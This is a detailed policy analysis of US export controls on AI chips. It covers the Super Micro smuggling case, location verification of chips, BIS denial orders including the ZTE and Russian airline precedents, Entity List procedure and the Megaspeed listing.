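According to the government, the checks failed for a long time. The alleged conspiracy began around October 2023, and Company-1 took delivery of $2.5 billion worth of servers even though Super Micro's compliance team had doubts and asked questions. By the time a Commerce Department officer visited the warehouse, the servers the officer had come to see were in China. Prosecutors have not mentioned any chips that this inspection kept out of China, though an inspection 18 months earlier might have stopped hundreds of millions of dollars' worth from getting there.

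The December inspection worked much better as a way of catching people, and agents made arrests about three months later. The visit gave Sun a reason to handle fake servers in front of cameras and to talk to a federal officer, and prosecutors could use both. Proving that somebody lied to an American inspector doesn't require the foreign evidence needed to prove that particular servers reached China. Press reports don't describe the conduct behind the obstruction count, though the staged warehouse is the most likely candidate.

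Prosecutors haven't said why the inspection took place. If it was a routine check that uncovered the scheme, that is a strong argument for funding more of them. If investigators already suspected Company-1 and sent the officer to see what its people would do, the tip or records that raised the suspicion deserve most of the credit, and ten times as many routine checks might not have helped. The second seems more likely, because BIS chooses its checks partly from intelligence, and few buyers can have looked riskier than one with $2.5 billion of servers in storage. BIS has checked other large buyers too, including Megaspeed in 2025.

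### Checking a chip's location remotely

Location verification is attractive because the chip itself helps to show where it is. A replica that passes a visual inspection still can't respond to a message.

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the computer times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so an answer from there takes at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away,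 but can't make it arrive sooner.

Someone who extracted a chip's key could answer the test on its behalf from anywhere. A chip with no internet connection can't answer, and the buyer may have a good reason to keep it offline, such as running a secure data center. A missing answer would therefore be a reason to send an inspector, but it wouldn't prove diversion by itself. The test also can't detect remote rental, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur stays there when a Chinese company rents it.

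Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on controlled chips, and sellers would have to report diverted chips. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills, including measures on advanced chips, according to Roll Call. Those bills would still have to pass the full House and the Senate.

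In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected to back doors and remote "kill switches", saying they would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The commercial worry is real, because Chinese regulators had summoned the company the month before over alleged back doors in one of its chips, and foreign buyers who think Washington can watch their data centers may prefer a Chinese supplier. But a timing test is much less intrusive than a kill switch, because it can reveal roughly where a chip is without giving anyone control over it. The security argument is strongest against a badly designed version of the test, with a hidden channel that outsiders could exploit.

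Nvidia has since promised its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. If customers can choose whether to run it, it will mostly help Nvidia confirm that honest customers are complying, because Company-1, as prosecutors describe it, would have left it off.

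## Denial orders

A denial order lets BIS cut a person or company off from American goods without waiting for a trial. In 2018, one such order stopped the main operations of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, in less than four weeks. As of 6 December 2026, no denial order in an AI-chip case was publicly known, although some of the alleged smuggling closely matches conduct for which BIS can issue one.

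### What an order forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the same standard wording for denial orders since 1996, and *Part 764* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) prints it in full. A denied person may not apply for or use an export license, or negotiate, buy, receive, use, sell, store, ship or finance American exports that are subject to the EAR, or benefit in any way from a deal in them. Because the ban covers use, a denied company can't safely keep running American servers that it bought lawfully years before.

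The rest of the wording applies to everyone else, American or foreign. Nobody may:

- export, reexport or transfer anything subject to the EAR to the denied person or on their behalf;
- help them acquire goods exported from the United States, for instance by lending the money;
- buy such goods from them;
- obtain goods from them inside the United States with reason to know that someone will export them;
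- install, maintain, repair, modify or test American exports that they own or control.

Only the ban on obtaining goods inside the United States depends on what the other party knows. A freight company that ships a server to a denied person violates the order even if it never checked BIS's public list, though BIS would probably fine it less than one that checked and shipped anyway.

Most of these bans cover only goods exported from the United States, so they don't apply to the many AI servers that never enter the country. However, the ban on supplying the denied person covers anything subject to the EAR, so nobody could sell a denied company in Malaysia an H100 made in Taiwan. But a local technician could repair a Taiwan-built server that the company already owned, as long as the job used no parts or software exported from the United States.

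BIS can extend an order to people and companies connected with the denied person through ownership, control or business ties, which makes it harder for that person to evade the order under a new name. It can also issue a narrower order or authorize a particular deal. The State Department can refuse arms-export licenses to anyone under a denial order, and the Defense Department can suspend a company from government contracts over export violations.

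### One sale under two measures

An Entity List entry is a license requirement for goods going to the listed company, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. Suppose a Singapore company owns ten H100 servers that an American manufacturer shipped to it from California, and in December 2026 it wants to sell them to a Japanese university.

A company on the Entity List can sell H100 servers to a Japanese university without a license, because the listing restricts what the company receives. If the company is under a denial order, it may not sell the servers and the university may not buy them.

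The two measures also differ when the company is the buyer. A university that wanted to sell servers to a listed company could apply for a license, though BIS would probably refuse it. If the company were under a denial order, an ordinary license would not allow the sale, and the university would need special permission from BIS.

BIS also needs different grounds, since a risk is enough for the Entity List but not for a denial order.

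### Four kinds of order

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 766* contains the procedures.

| Kind | Legal basis | What BIS must show | Length | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary order | Section 766.24 | The order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation | Up to 180 days. BIS can renew it any number of times, for up to a year at a time if apparent violations continue | Oppose a renewal in writing, or appeal to an administrative law judge at any time |
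| Order after an administrative case | Sections 764.3 and 766.17, or 766.18 for settlements | A violation, more likely than not, unless the parties settle | No maximum in the regulations | The Under Secretary who heads BIS reviews the judge's decision, and a federal court may review the result. Nobody can appeal a settlement |
| Order after a conviction | Section 766.25 | A conviction for one of the listed offenses | Up to 10 years from the conviction | Comment in writing beforehand, then appeal within the Commerce Department |
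| Suspended order that BIS activates | Sections 766.17(c) and 766.18(c) | A breach of the probation terms | Set in the original order | Respond to BIS's notice, to the extent the signing official allows |

A temporary denial order is the quickest kind to get. BIS's enforcement staff ask the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement to sign it, and the target usually learns of it only afterwards. BIS can show that a violation is "imminent" by showing that future violations are likely, even if they aren't close in time. As evidence, it can point to conduct that was "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again". A company that sent servers to China behind false papers last year could face an order today, even if BIS knew of no planned shipment.

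An appeal against a temporary order takes about three weeks if everyone meets the deadlines, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The judge only makes a recommendation to the Under Secretary, who upholds the order if there is "reason to believe" that it is needed to prevent an imminent violation. BIS has to meet a much higher standard to impose a fine. The appeal is also a weak check because the Under Secretary heads BIS, which requested the order.

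One temporary denial order can cover a whole network. In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published one naming Kirill Gordei and several trading and logistics companies, with addresses in Izmir, Dubai and a suburb of Belgrade, among other places. Chip smugglers allegedly use similar chains of small companies in several countries.

An administrative case is slower, though it should normally finish within a year. BIS sends a charging letter, the company has 30 days to answer, and either side can demand a hearing. If the company doesn't answer, the judge must treat the charges as true, so BIS can win by default against a Hong Kong shell company without getting anyone into an American courtroom.

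### Orders after a conviction

Most of BIS's routine denial orders probably follow criminal cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that it issued 29 of them in fiscal year 2025 and that its investigations led to 65 convictions. Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) lists the underlying offenses, which include violations of ECRA, outbound smuggling and conspiracy under section 371. In the AI-chip cases so far, the publicly known guilty pleas have been to offenses of these kinds, so those defendants are eligible for denial orders.

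The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to impose a denial order, and for how long, based on the seriousness of the crime, the sentence and any steps the person has taken to put things right. The denial period starts at the conviction, however late BIS issues the order. *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2025) concerns Richard Shih, a Californian who conspired to export goods to Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS published it in December 2025, nine months after the conviction.

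Others took much longer. On the same day, BIS published an order against Jose Raul Paredes Arispe, more than two years after a Florida court convicted him. It also published an order against a man named Gau that would expire less than three months later, on 10 March 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Order Denying Export Privileges*, 2025). Gau was convicted in March 2022, according to PolicyRisk's *Arizona Man Barred from US Exports Over China Tech Leak*, so more than nine-tenths of his four-year ban had passed before BIS published it.

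The ban also runs while the person is in prison. BIS addressed the Arispe order to a federal prison in Georgia, and its *Order Denying Export Privileges* against Kevin Uriel Garza, a Texas ammunition smuggler, to one in Alabama. Neither man was likely to export anything from prison, so the order starts to matter after release, when it can keep a dealer with contacts and know-how out of the trade. Someone who served four years would have at most six years of the ban left.

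### ZTE breaks its settlement

BIS can also suspend a denial order that a company accepts in a settlement, keeping the option to activate it during a probation period. Several recent corporate settlements contain such a clause. The best-known case is ZTE, of Shenzhen, whose suspended order BIS activated in April 2018. The activation order explains BIS's reasons in unusual detail (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*).

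ZTE had sold American-made routers, servers and microprocessors to Iran in breach of the US embargo, and shipped telecommunications equipment to North Korea. Its legal department wrote a memo in 2011 on how to evade the controls, and its chief executive approved it. During the US investigation, ZTE falsely said it had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012. In early 2016 it set up a "Contract Data Induction Team" to destroy or alter records of its later Iranian business. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000.

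In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations, 96 of which involved obstructing the investigation. It agreed to civil and criminal penalties of about $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million, so ZTE paid $892 million. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order and suspended it on condition that ZTE committed no further export violations, submitted six audit reports and answered BIS's questions truthfully.

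ZTE broke the last condition within months. It had told the US government, in letters of November 2016 and July 2017, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for their current titles, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and it sent them about a month after BIS asked. All but one of the employees whose bonuses were at issue had received their 2016 bonuses.

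BIS gave notice on 13 March that it might activate the order, and ZTE replied three days later. ZTE mainly argued that it would make no sense to risk another $300 million fine, and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company", to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. It asked BIS to wait for the results of an internal investigation. BIS answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout, that its reasons for lying didn't matter, and that if $892 million in penalties had not made the company truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to. On 15 April BIS activated the full denial order, to run until 13 March 2025.

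ZTE's argument was a weak defense, since the company had already admitted that the statements were false, but it made a better case that the penalty was disproportionate. BIS acted because ZTE had lied about disciplining staff, and it never claimed that ZTE had illegally shipped anything since the settlement. In its public statement, ZTE (2018) said that it had trained more than 65,000 employees in export compliance, spent over $50 million on compliance in 2017 and given an independent monitor 132,000 pages of documents.

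### Eighty-nine days

American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass for its phones, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. ZTE could not replace them quickly. By 6 May it had asked the Commerce Department to suspend the ban, and on 9 May, 24 days after the order, it announced that its main operations had stopped (Chan, 2018, *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban*). Meyer (2018) thought at the time that the ban might have finished the company (*One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*).

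On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, saying "Too many jobs in China lost." He did so against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). Commerce and ZTE signed a new settlement in June. ZTE paid $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, and BIS ended the ban on 13 July, after 89 days (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018). The total civil penalty was $1.761 billion, including the $361 million that ZTE had paid BIS in 2017.

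ZTE also replaced its entire board and senior leadership. BIS required it to pay for a team of compliance coordinators, chosen by BIS and reporting to it, for ten years. A new suspended denial order runs for the same period, until June 2028. If BIS finds that ZTE has broken the terms, it can activate the order for ten years from the date of that finding.

Caixin Global's *ZTE Faces Renewed US Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025) reports that ZTE had a net loss of 7.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2018. The $1 billion penalty ZTE paid to have the ban lifted was worth about 6.5 billion yuan, so if ZTE booked it in that half, most of the loss came from the penalty rather than the stoppage.

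Caixin also describes a US investigation into whether ZTE paid bribes in South America, which could cost ZTE more than $1 billion. The investigation probably won't trigger the suspended denial order, because the 2017 probation terms concerned export law and the 2018 terms appear to as well.

### What each side took from it

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross argued that the suspended order, the escrow money and the compliance team would together protect national security (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018)). BIS probably would not have got these terms without the ban. In 2017, when it had only threatened one, it got a smaller fine and promises that ZTE didn't keep.

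Critics of the deal objected that the ban ended for the wrong reason. BIS had reasoned in April that more fines were unlikely to reform ZTE, but in June it accepted a fine more than three times as large as the one it had dismissed. ZTE's new leadership and the monitors partly answer that objection. But during trade talks with China, the President had publicly told the Commerce Department to get a deal done, so any large company that later faced a denial order could hope for similar treatment. Senators led by Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen tried to restore the penalties through that year's defense bill, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision.

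The ban also hurt people and companies that had broken no rules. ZTE was the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States, according to JD Supra, and the order cut its customers off from parts and software. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, a law firm's client alert, describes effects on network operators and phone owners around the world. American suppliers immediately lost a large customer. The ban could also lead foreign manufacturers to buy fewer American parts, which would weaken future denial orders.

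Of these interpretations, the one about the order's power needs the most qualification. The order worked so quickly because ZTE had to keep buying parts for the products it assembled every day. A company that already has what it needs is much less vulnerable to such an order.

### Russian airlines

Russia's airlines are the clearest example. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States required a license to send aircraft or aircraft parts to Russia. The airlines already had large fleets of Boeing jets, and Airbus jets with enough American parts to fall under the EAR. BIS issued temporary denial orders against Aeroflot and other airlines starting in April 2022, and against Ural Airlines that October.

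The orders made it unlawful for anyone abroad to sell the airlines American spare parts or repair their American aircraft, though they could not take the planes away. BIS could also penalize foreign airports and maintenance firms that helped the airlines, which gave them a reason to refuse service.

More than four years later the orders are still in force. BIS says it renewed the one against Ural Airlines in April 2023, October 2023 and October 2024, and it did so again in 2025. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists a Federal Register notice of a 2026 renewal for Aeroflot, and its *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* lists one for Ural. BIS can therefore keep a temporary order in force for as long as it finds grounds to renew it.

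BIS can renew an order for a full year only if it finds a pattern of repeated or continuing apparent violations. Each yearly renewal therefore amounts to an official finding that the airline has apparently kept breaking the rules while under the order. The renewals are poor evidence that the orders changed the airlines' behavior, though without the orders the airlines might have found parts and repairs more cheaply and flown to more places.

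The airlines also had little reason to bargain. ZTE could regain its suppliers by paying a penalty and accepting monitors, but no promise to BIS would have let Aeroflot buy Boeing parts, because the license requirement for Russia would have remained.

A Chinese company with smuggled H100s in Shenzhen is in roughly the airlines' position. It already has the equipment, can't legally buy more without a license anyway, and has a government that is unlikely to help Washington enforce an order. A cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips is closer to ZTE, because it depends on future deliveries and an order could end its business within months.

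### The record in AI-chip cases

Web and news searches up to 6 December 2026 found no denial order, temporary or otherwise, against anyone in the AI-chip cases. BIS's long list of denied persons could include a minor dealer whom no journalist noticed, but an order against any of the main companies would almost certainly have made the news.

In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and six other companies to the Entity List instead of issuing a denial order. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This is close to the "likelihood of future violations" that would justify a temporary denial order, which one Commerce official could have signed without consulting other departments.

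Timing probably explains why BIS has published no denial orders against the defendants who have pleaded guilty. Only one of them has a reported sentence, from June 2026. BIS has taken between nine months and almost four years after a conviction to publish such orders, so the lack of one by December 2026 is weak evidence of its intentions.

The absence of temporary orders is harder to explain. If the allegations are true, Company-1, the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case, seems to fit the rule almost perfectly, because its purchases were enormous and the scheme was deliberate and covert. With an order in December 2025, after the visit to the warehouse full of dummy servers, the government would have told every seller in the world to stop dealing with Company-1.

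Secrecy is one possible reason. BIS must publish a temporary order and describe the violation it expects, although it can leave out details that would harm an investigation. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents went undercover and waited for the suspects to come back for their chips, which would have failed if BIS had announced its suspicions first. The same concern could explain why there was no order against Company-1 before the arrests in March 2026, but not why none became public in the next nine months, unless the company is still under investigation.

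A denial order would do little against many of the other targets. Janford Realtor and Hao Global were shell companies that arrests and seizures had already stopped, and a smuggler can register a new shell in days. BIS can extend an order to related companies, but it has to find them first.

Denial orders against large manufacturers pose the opposite problem. An order against Super Micro would stop it from exporting anything subject to the EAR and forbid others to export its goods. Its foreign customers could lose repairs and spare parts for servers they bought lawfully. Super Micro is also a large customer of Nvidia, so the order would hurt Nvidia too, though prosecutors haven't accused Nvidia of anything in the case. After ZTE, officials would also have to expect White House pressure to lift the order. If BIS ever finds Super Micro liable, a fine and a suspended denial order are much more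 likely than an active one.

Diplomacy may also matter. The administration held off on adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List, though officials had flagged them as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarized in Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. Officials who hesitate to list a Chinese company have even more reason to hesitate over a denial order. This explanation fits Chinese parties better than middlemen in Southeast Asia.

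The November 2026 chip rule suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is at least considering denial orders. In the rule, BIS lists "temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in such activities" among the possible responses to evasion, next to Entity List designations. The EAR has no measure with that exact name. The most natural reading is that the phrase means temporary denial orders, though BIS may want to keep room for something narrower, such as halting only AI chip exports to one company.

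If BIS does mean denial orders, foreign data centers are the most likely targets. An operator that kept renting Chinese companies more computing power than the rule allows without a license, after the grace period ended, would be committing the kind of continuing violation that leads BIS to keep renewing its orders against airlines. An order would forbid anyone to sell the operator more AI chips and would cut off software and repairs from the United States. The operator's existing chips would keep running, so whether it complied with the rule would depend on how soon it needed new ones.

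## The Entity List and the Megaspeed listing

BIS chose a listing over a denial order for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had become Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which identifies foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply because of a national-security or foreign-policy risk. BIS cited a risk that the seven would take part in diversion but did not find that any of them had done so. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

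### How a company gets onto the list

BIS first published the Entity List in 1997 to name parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. It now covers any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury are members. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's listing notices, the committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so any participating department can block a removal.

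The committee's procedures are in supplement no. 5 to part 744 of the EAR. Any member can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair, Commerce, circulates the proposal, unless every member agrees to postpone the vote. A proposal has no deadline for a vote until Commerce circulates it.

The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has been or is involved in such activities, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, according to a notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). American courts also require "specific and articulable facts" before a police officer may briefly stop someone in the street, a lower standard than for an arrest. The committee holds no hearing before listing a company, and it usually publishes its reasons in a few sentences without the supporting facts.

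### What a listing restricts

Each entry states which goods need a license and how BIS will review applications. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. If BIS lists a Singapore company, an American distributor that could previously sell it an office laptop without a license would now need one. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, the end user or an intermediate recipient. Exporters can always apply for a license (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but few have much reason to expect one.

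A listed company keeps the equipment and other property it already owns. It gradually loses support for its equipment, however, because spare parts and software updates from the United States also need licenses (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). BIS treats any dealing with a listed party, even a lawful purchase from it, as a red flag and recommends caution.

BIS normally allows a grace period for goods already in transit. When it listed a large group of companies in March 2025, the exemption covered shipments that were aboard a carrier on the effective date under an actual order, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *exports restricted to 82 more entities*. A server the customer had paid for didn't qualify if it was still in the seller's warehouse. The Megaspeed rule gave shipments already in transit 30 days from 23 November to arrive.

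A company can apply to the committee to be removed from the list by arguing that the reasons for listing it were wrong or no longer hold. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, though the legal work probably takes longer. In November 2025, BIS removed one Chinese company and six of its aliases, according to PolicyRisk's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade*.

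Companies can also change their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company renamed itself. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) uses this example to argue that the list loses value when BIS stops updating it.

### Footnote 4

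The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can mark an Entity List entry with "Footnote 4", which adds a foreign direct product rule that applies only to the marked companies. For them, the rule expands "items subject to the EAR" to include certain goods made abroad, as BIS explained when it listed the Chinese chip designer Sophgo.

A Taiwanese factory might sell a networking chip that has hardly any American parts and is too weak for the AI chip controls. The chip may not be subject to the EAR. In that case, the factory can sell it without a license to a company with an ordinary Entity List entry. But if the buyer's entry has Footnote 4, the chip is subject to the EAR as long as it was made with certain American technology, software or equipment, as most modern chips are, and the factory needs a license.

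BIS introduced the footnote with the first AI chip controls in October 2022. The separate foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips then covered only certain destinations, so the footnote closed a gap when a Chinese company bought chips through another country.

### Inspur, Sophgo and other earlier listings

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and related companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, to the Entity List, all with Footnote 4 designations. BIS said the companies had supported the development of advanced chips that help China build weapons and surveillance systems, and cited a risk of diversion to Huawei.

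The effect of a listing can depend heavily on which company BIS names, as the case of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, shows. BIS listed the parent, Inspur Group, in 2023. Chip suppliers then had to work out whether they could still sell to its subsidiaries, and executives from Nvidia and AMD faced questions about their dealings, according to BusinessLIVE's *Dozens more Chinese entities added to US export blacklist, including Inspur units* (2025). Intel and IBM soon resumed business with subsidiaries. One of these, Inspur Electronic Information, moved its registered address to about two kilometers from its parent, reports TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*.

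BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, saying they had helped develop supercomputers for the Chinese military. It added Nettrix in the same round. Former executives of Sugon, a supercomputer maker, started Nettrix after BIS listed Sugon in 2019, so the successor company traded largely as normal for almost six years.

The March 2025 round also included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which BIS accused of developing AI models and chips for military purposes. The academy said the decision had no factual basis and asked for it to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The committee doesn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

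### The Affiliates Rule

BIS created the Affiliates Rule to address cases like Inspur's. The rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company they own at least 50 percent of, even if BIS has never named it. The Treasury Department has long used the same threshold for financial sanctions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said it chose 50 percent to limit the extra burden on business.

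The rule adds stakes together and follows them down a chain of companies:

- If one listed company owns 30 percent of a subsidiary and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the rule applies.
- If a listed company owns 60 percent of company B, and B owns 60 percent of company C, the rule applies to both. The listed company's economic share of C is only 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), but B is itself a restricted company and owns more than half of C.
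- If a listed company owns one-third of a subsidiary and no other restricted party has a stake, the rule doesn't apply.

It also works only downward. Listing a subsidiary puts no restriction on its parent.

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that it covered about 20,000 more companies in China alone. The rule would have made it much harder to escape a listing by trading through subsidiaries, but sellers would also have had to research the owners of each customer, which can be difficult in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) temporarily licensed some transactions with the newly covered affiliates until 28 November.

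The rule applied for only six weeks. China retaliated, and the two governments agreed to a truce after President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. A few days before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The agency gave no substantive reason, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out that the new date matches the end of the extended truce. The law firm stresses that BIS has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice.

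BIS also added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing more than 13 months later. From 2018 to 2024, it had made additions every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher.

### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed grew out of the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Alice Huang helped spin the business off in early 2023 and sold it that November to Swiftdata, a Singapore company, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times.

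The change of owner matters legally because BIS's license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies took effect in the same month. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement had applied ever since, as The National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains. A Singapore subsidiary of 7Road would have needed licenses that a Singapore-owned company did not. The change of owner could have had purely commercial reasons, and Nvidia denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had ties to China. But if investigators found that a Chinese company still controlled Megaspeed, every unlicensed sale of advanced chips to it would have been a violation, even if the chips never left Malaysia.

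Megaspeed's most important known customer was Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. In January 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was to rent computing power. On 18 June Apex prepaid up to nearly $474 million. Server imports began around the same time. Indonesian customs recorded 60 units of H200 servers on 12 June, and Malaysian customs recorded 30 servers with H800s on 21 June. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia originally made for China.

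By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian trade records. That is more than a thousand times the cash Megaspeed held in the year it was founded, and the company has not said where the money came from. Much of it may have come from prepayments. Reuters, citing an unnamed person, reported that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies in the region (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, The Business Times).

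Reuters later obtained internal Megaspeed documents on 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. According to Enter.co's Spanish-language account, *Megaspeed*, that total includes deposits, loans, data-center leases, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it isn't the amount Megaspeed spent on chips. For example, it could include both a customer's deposit and the servers that Megaspeed bought with it.

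The hardware orders are more informative. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, approved four orders for H100 and H200 servers from Aivres, a California server maker whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur. If the orders don't overlap, they come to:

2,362 + 2,248 + 1,088 + 818 = 6,516 servers

for about $1.59 billion, or roughly $244,000 each. This is close to the price of the eight-chip servers in other smuggling cases, so the orders probably covered about 52,000 chips. A data center with that many would exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access by renting less than 2 percent of them to Chinese companies.

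Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* reports that the documents do not identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware went to China. The outlet has also linked to a report that restricted Nvidia chips had turned up at a Shanghai data center connected with Megaspeed. If investigators confirm that report, it would be much stronger evidence of diversion than purchases or prepayments.

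Even without any smuggling, renting chips to Alibaba could also have broken the rules if Alibaba was the real purchaser or the majority user under BIS's current reading of its 2023 rule. A customer that pays for servers before the data center orders them looks somewhat like a purchaser. Megaspeed and its suppliers could cite BIS's earlier guidance on remote access in their defense.

### From an investigation to a "no sell" list

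The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales mattered because Megaspeed's subsidiaries bought much of their hardware from server makers like Aivres.

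In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents, with Singaporean police, conducted an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation. The statement gives no date for the handover and announces no charges.

Megaspeed says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal chip transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. The US government's description of the June check doesn't include the result, and a clean result would not rule out rentals or earlier shipments.

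A "no sell" list is a company's own decision and does not legally bind anyone else. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on the Biden administration's National Security Council, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the list, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). McGuire asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.

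The internal documents support the concern. They show that in July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 units with Nvidia's newer GB300 chips from Aivres, worth $804 million, plus $136 million of components. The approved order does not prove delivery, but it shows that Megaspeed's group was still trying to buy in the month after Nvidia's decision.

### Treasury against Commerce

BIS left Megaspeed off the Entity List for the next 17 months. The delay became a public issue after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 following reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation "groundless", and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion about it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

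The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen", according to *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls* in The Straits Times. He said the Treasury's deputy secretary had also been pressing for the listing.

Bessent's account is a little puzzling under the committee's rules. The Trade Representative isn't a member, but Treasury, State and Defense would have a majority with three votes if Treasury was taking part. If it wasn't, State and Defense had only two of the four votes. Most likely, no vote took place because Commerce, as chair, never circulated a proposal. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.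 The committee's rules already set a 30-day limit, but it is of little use if the chair decides when the 30 days begin.

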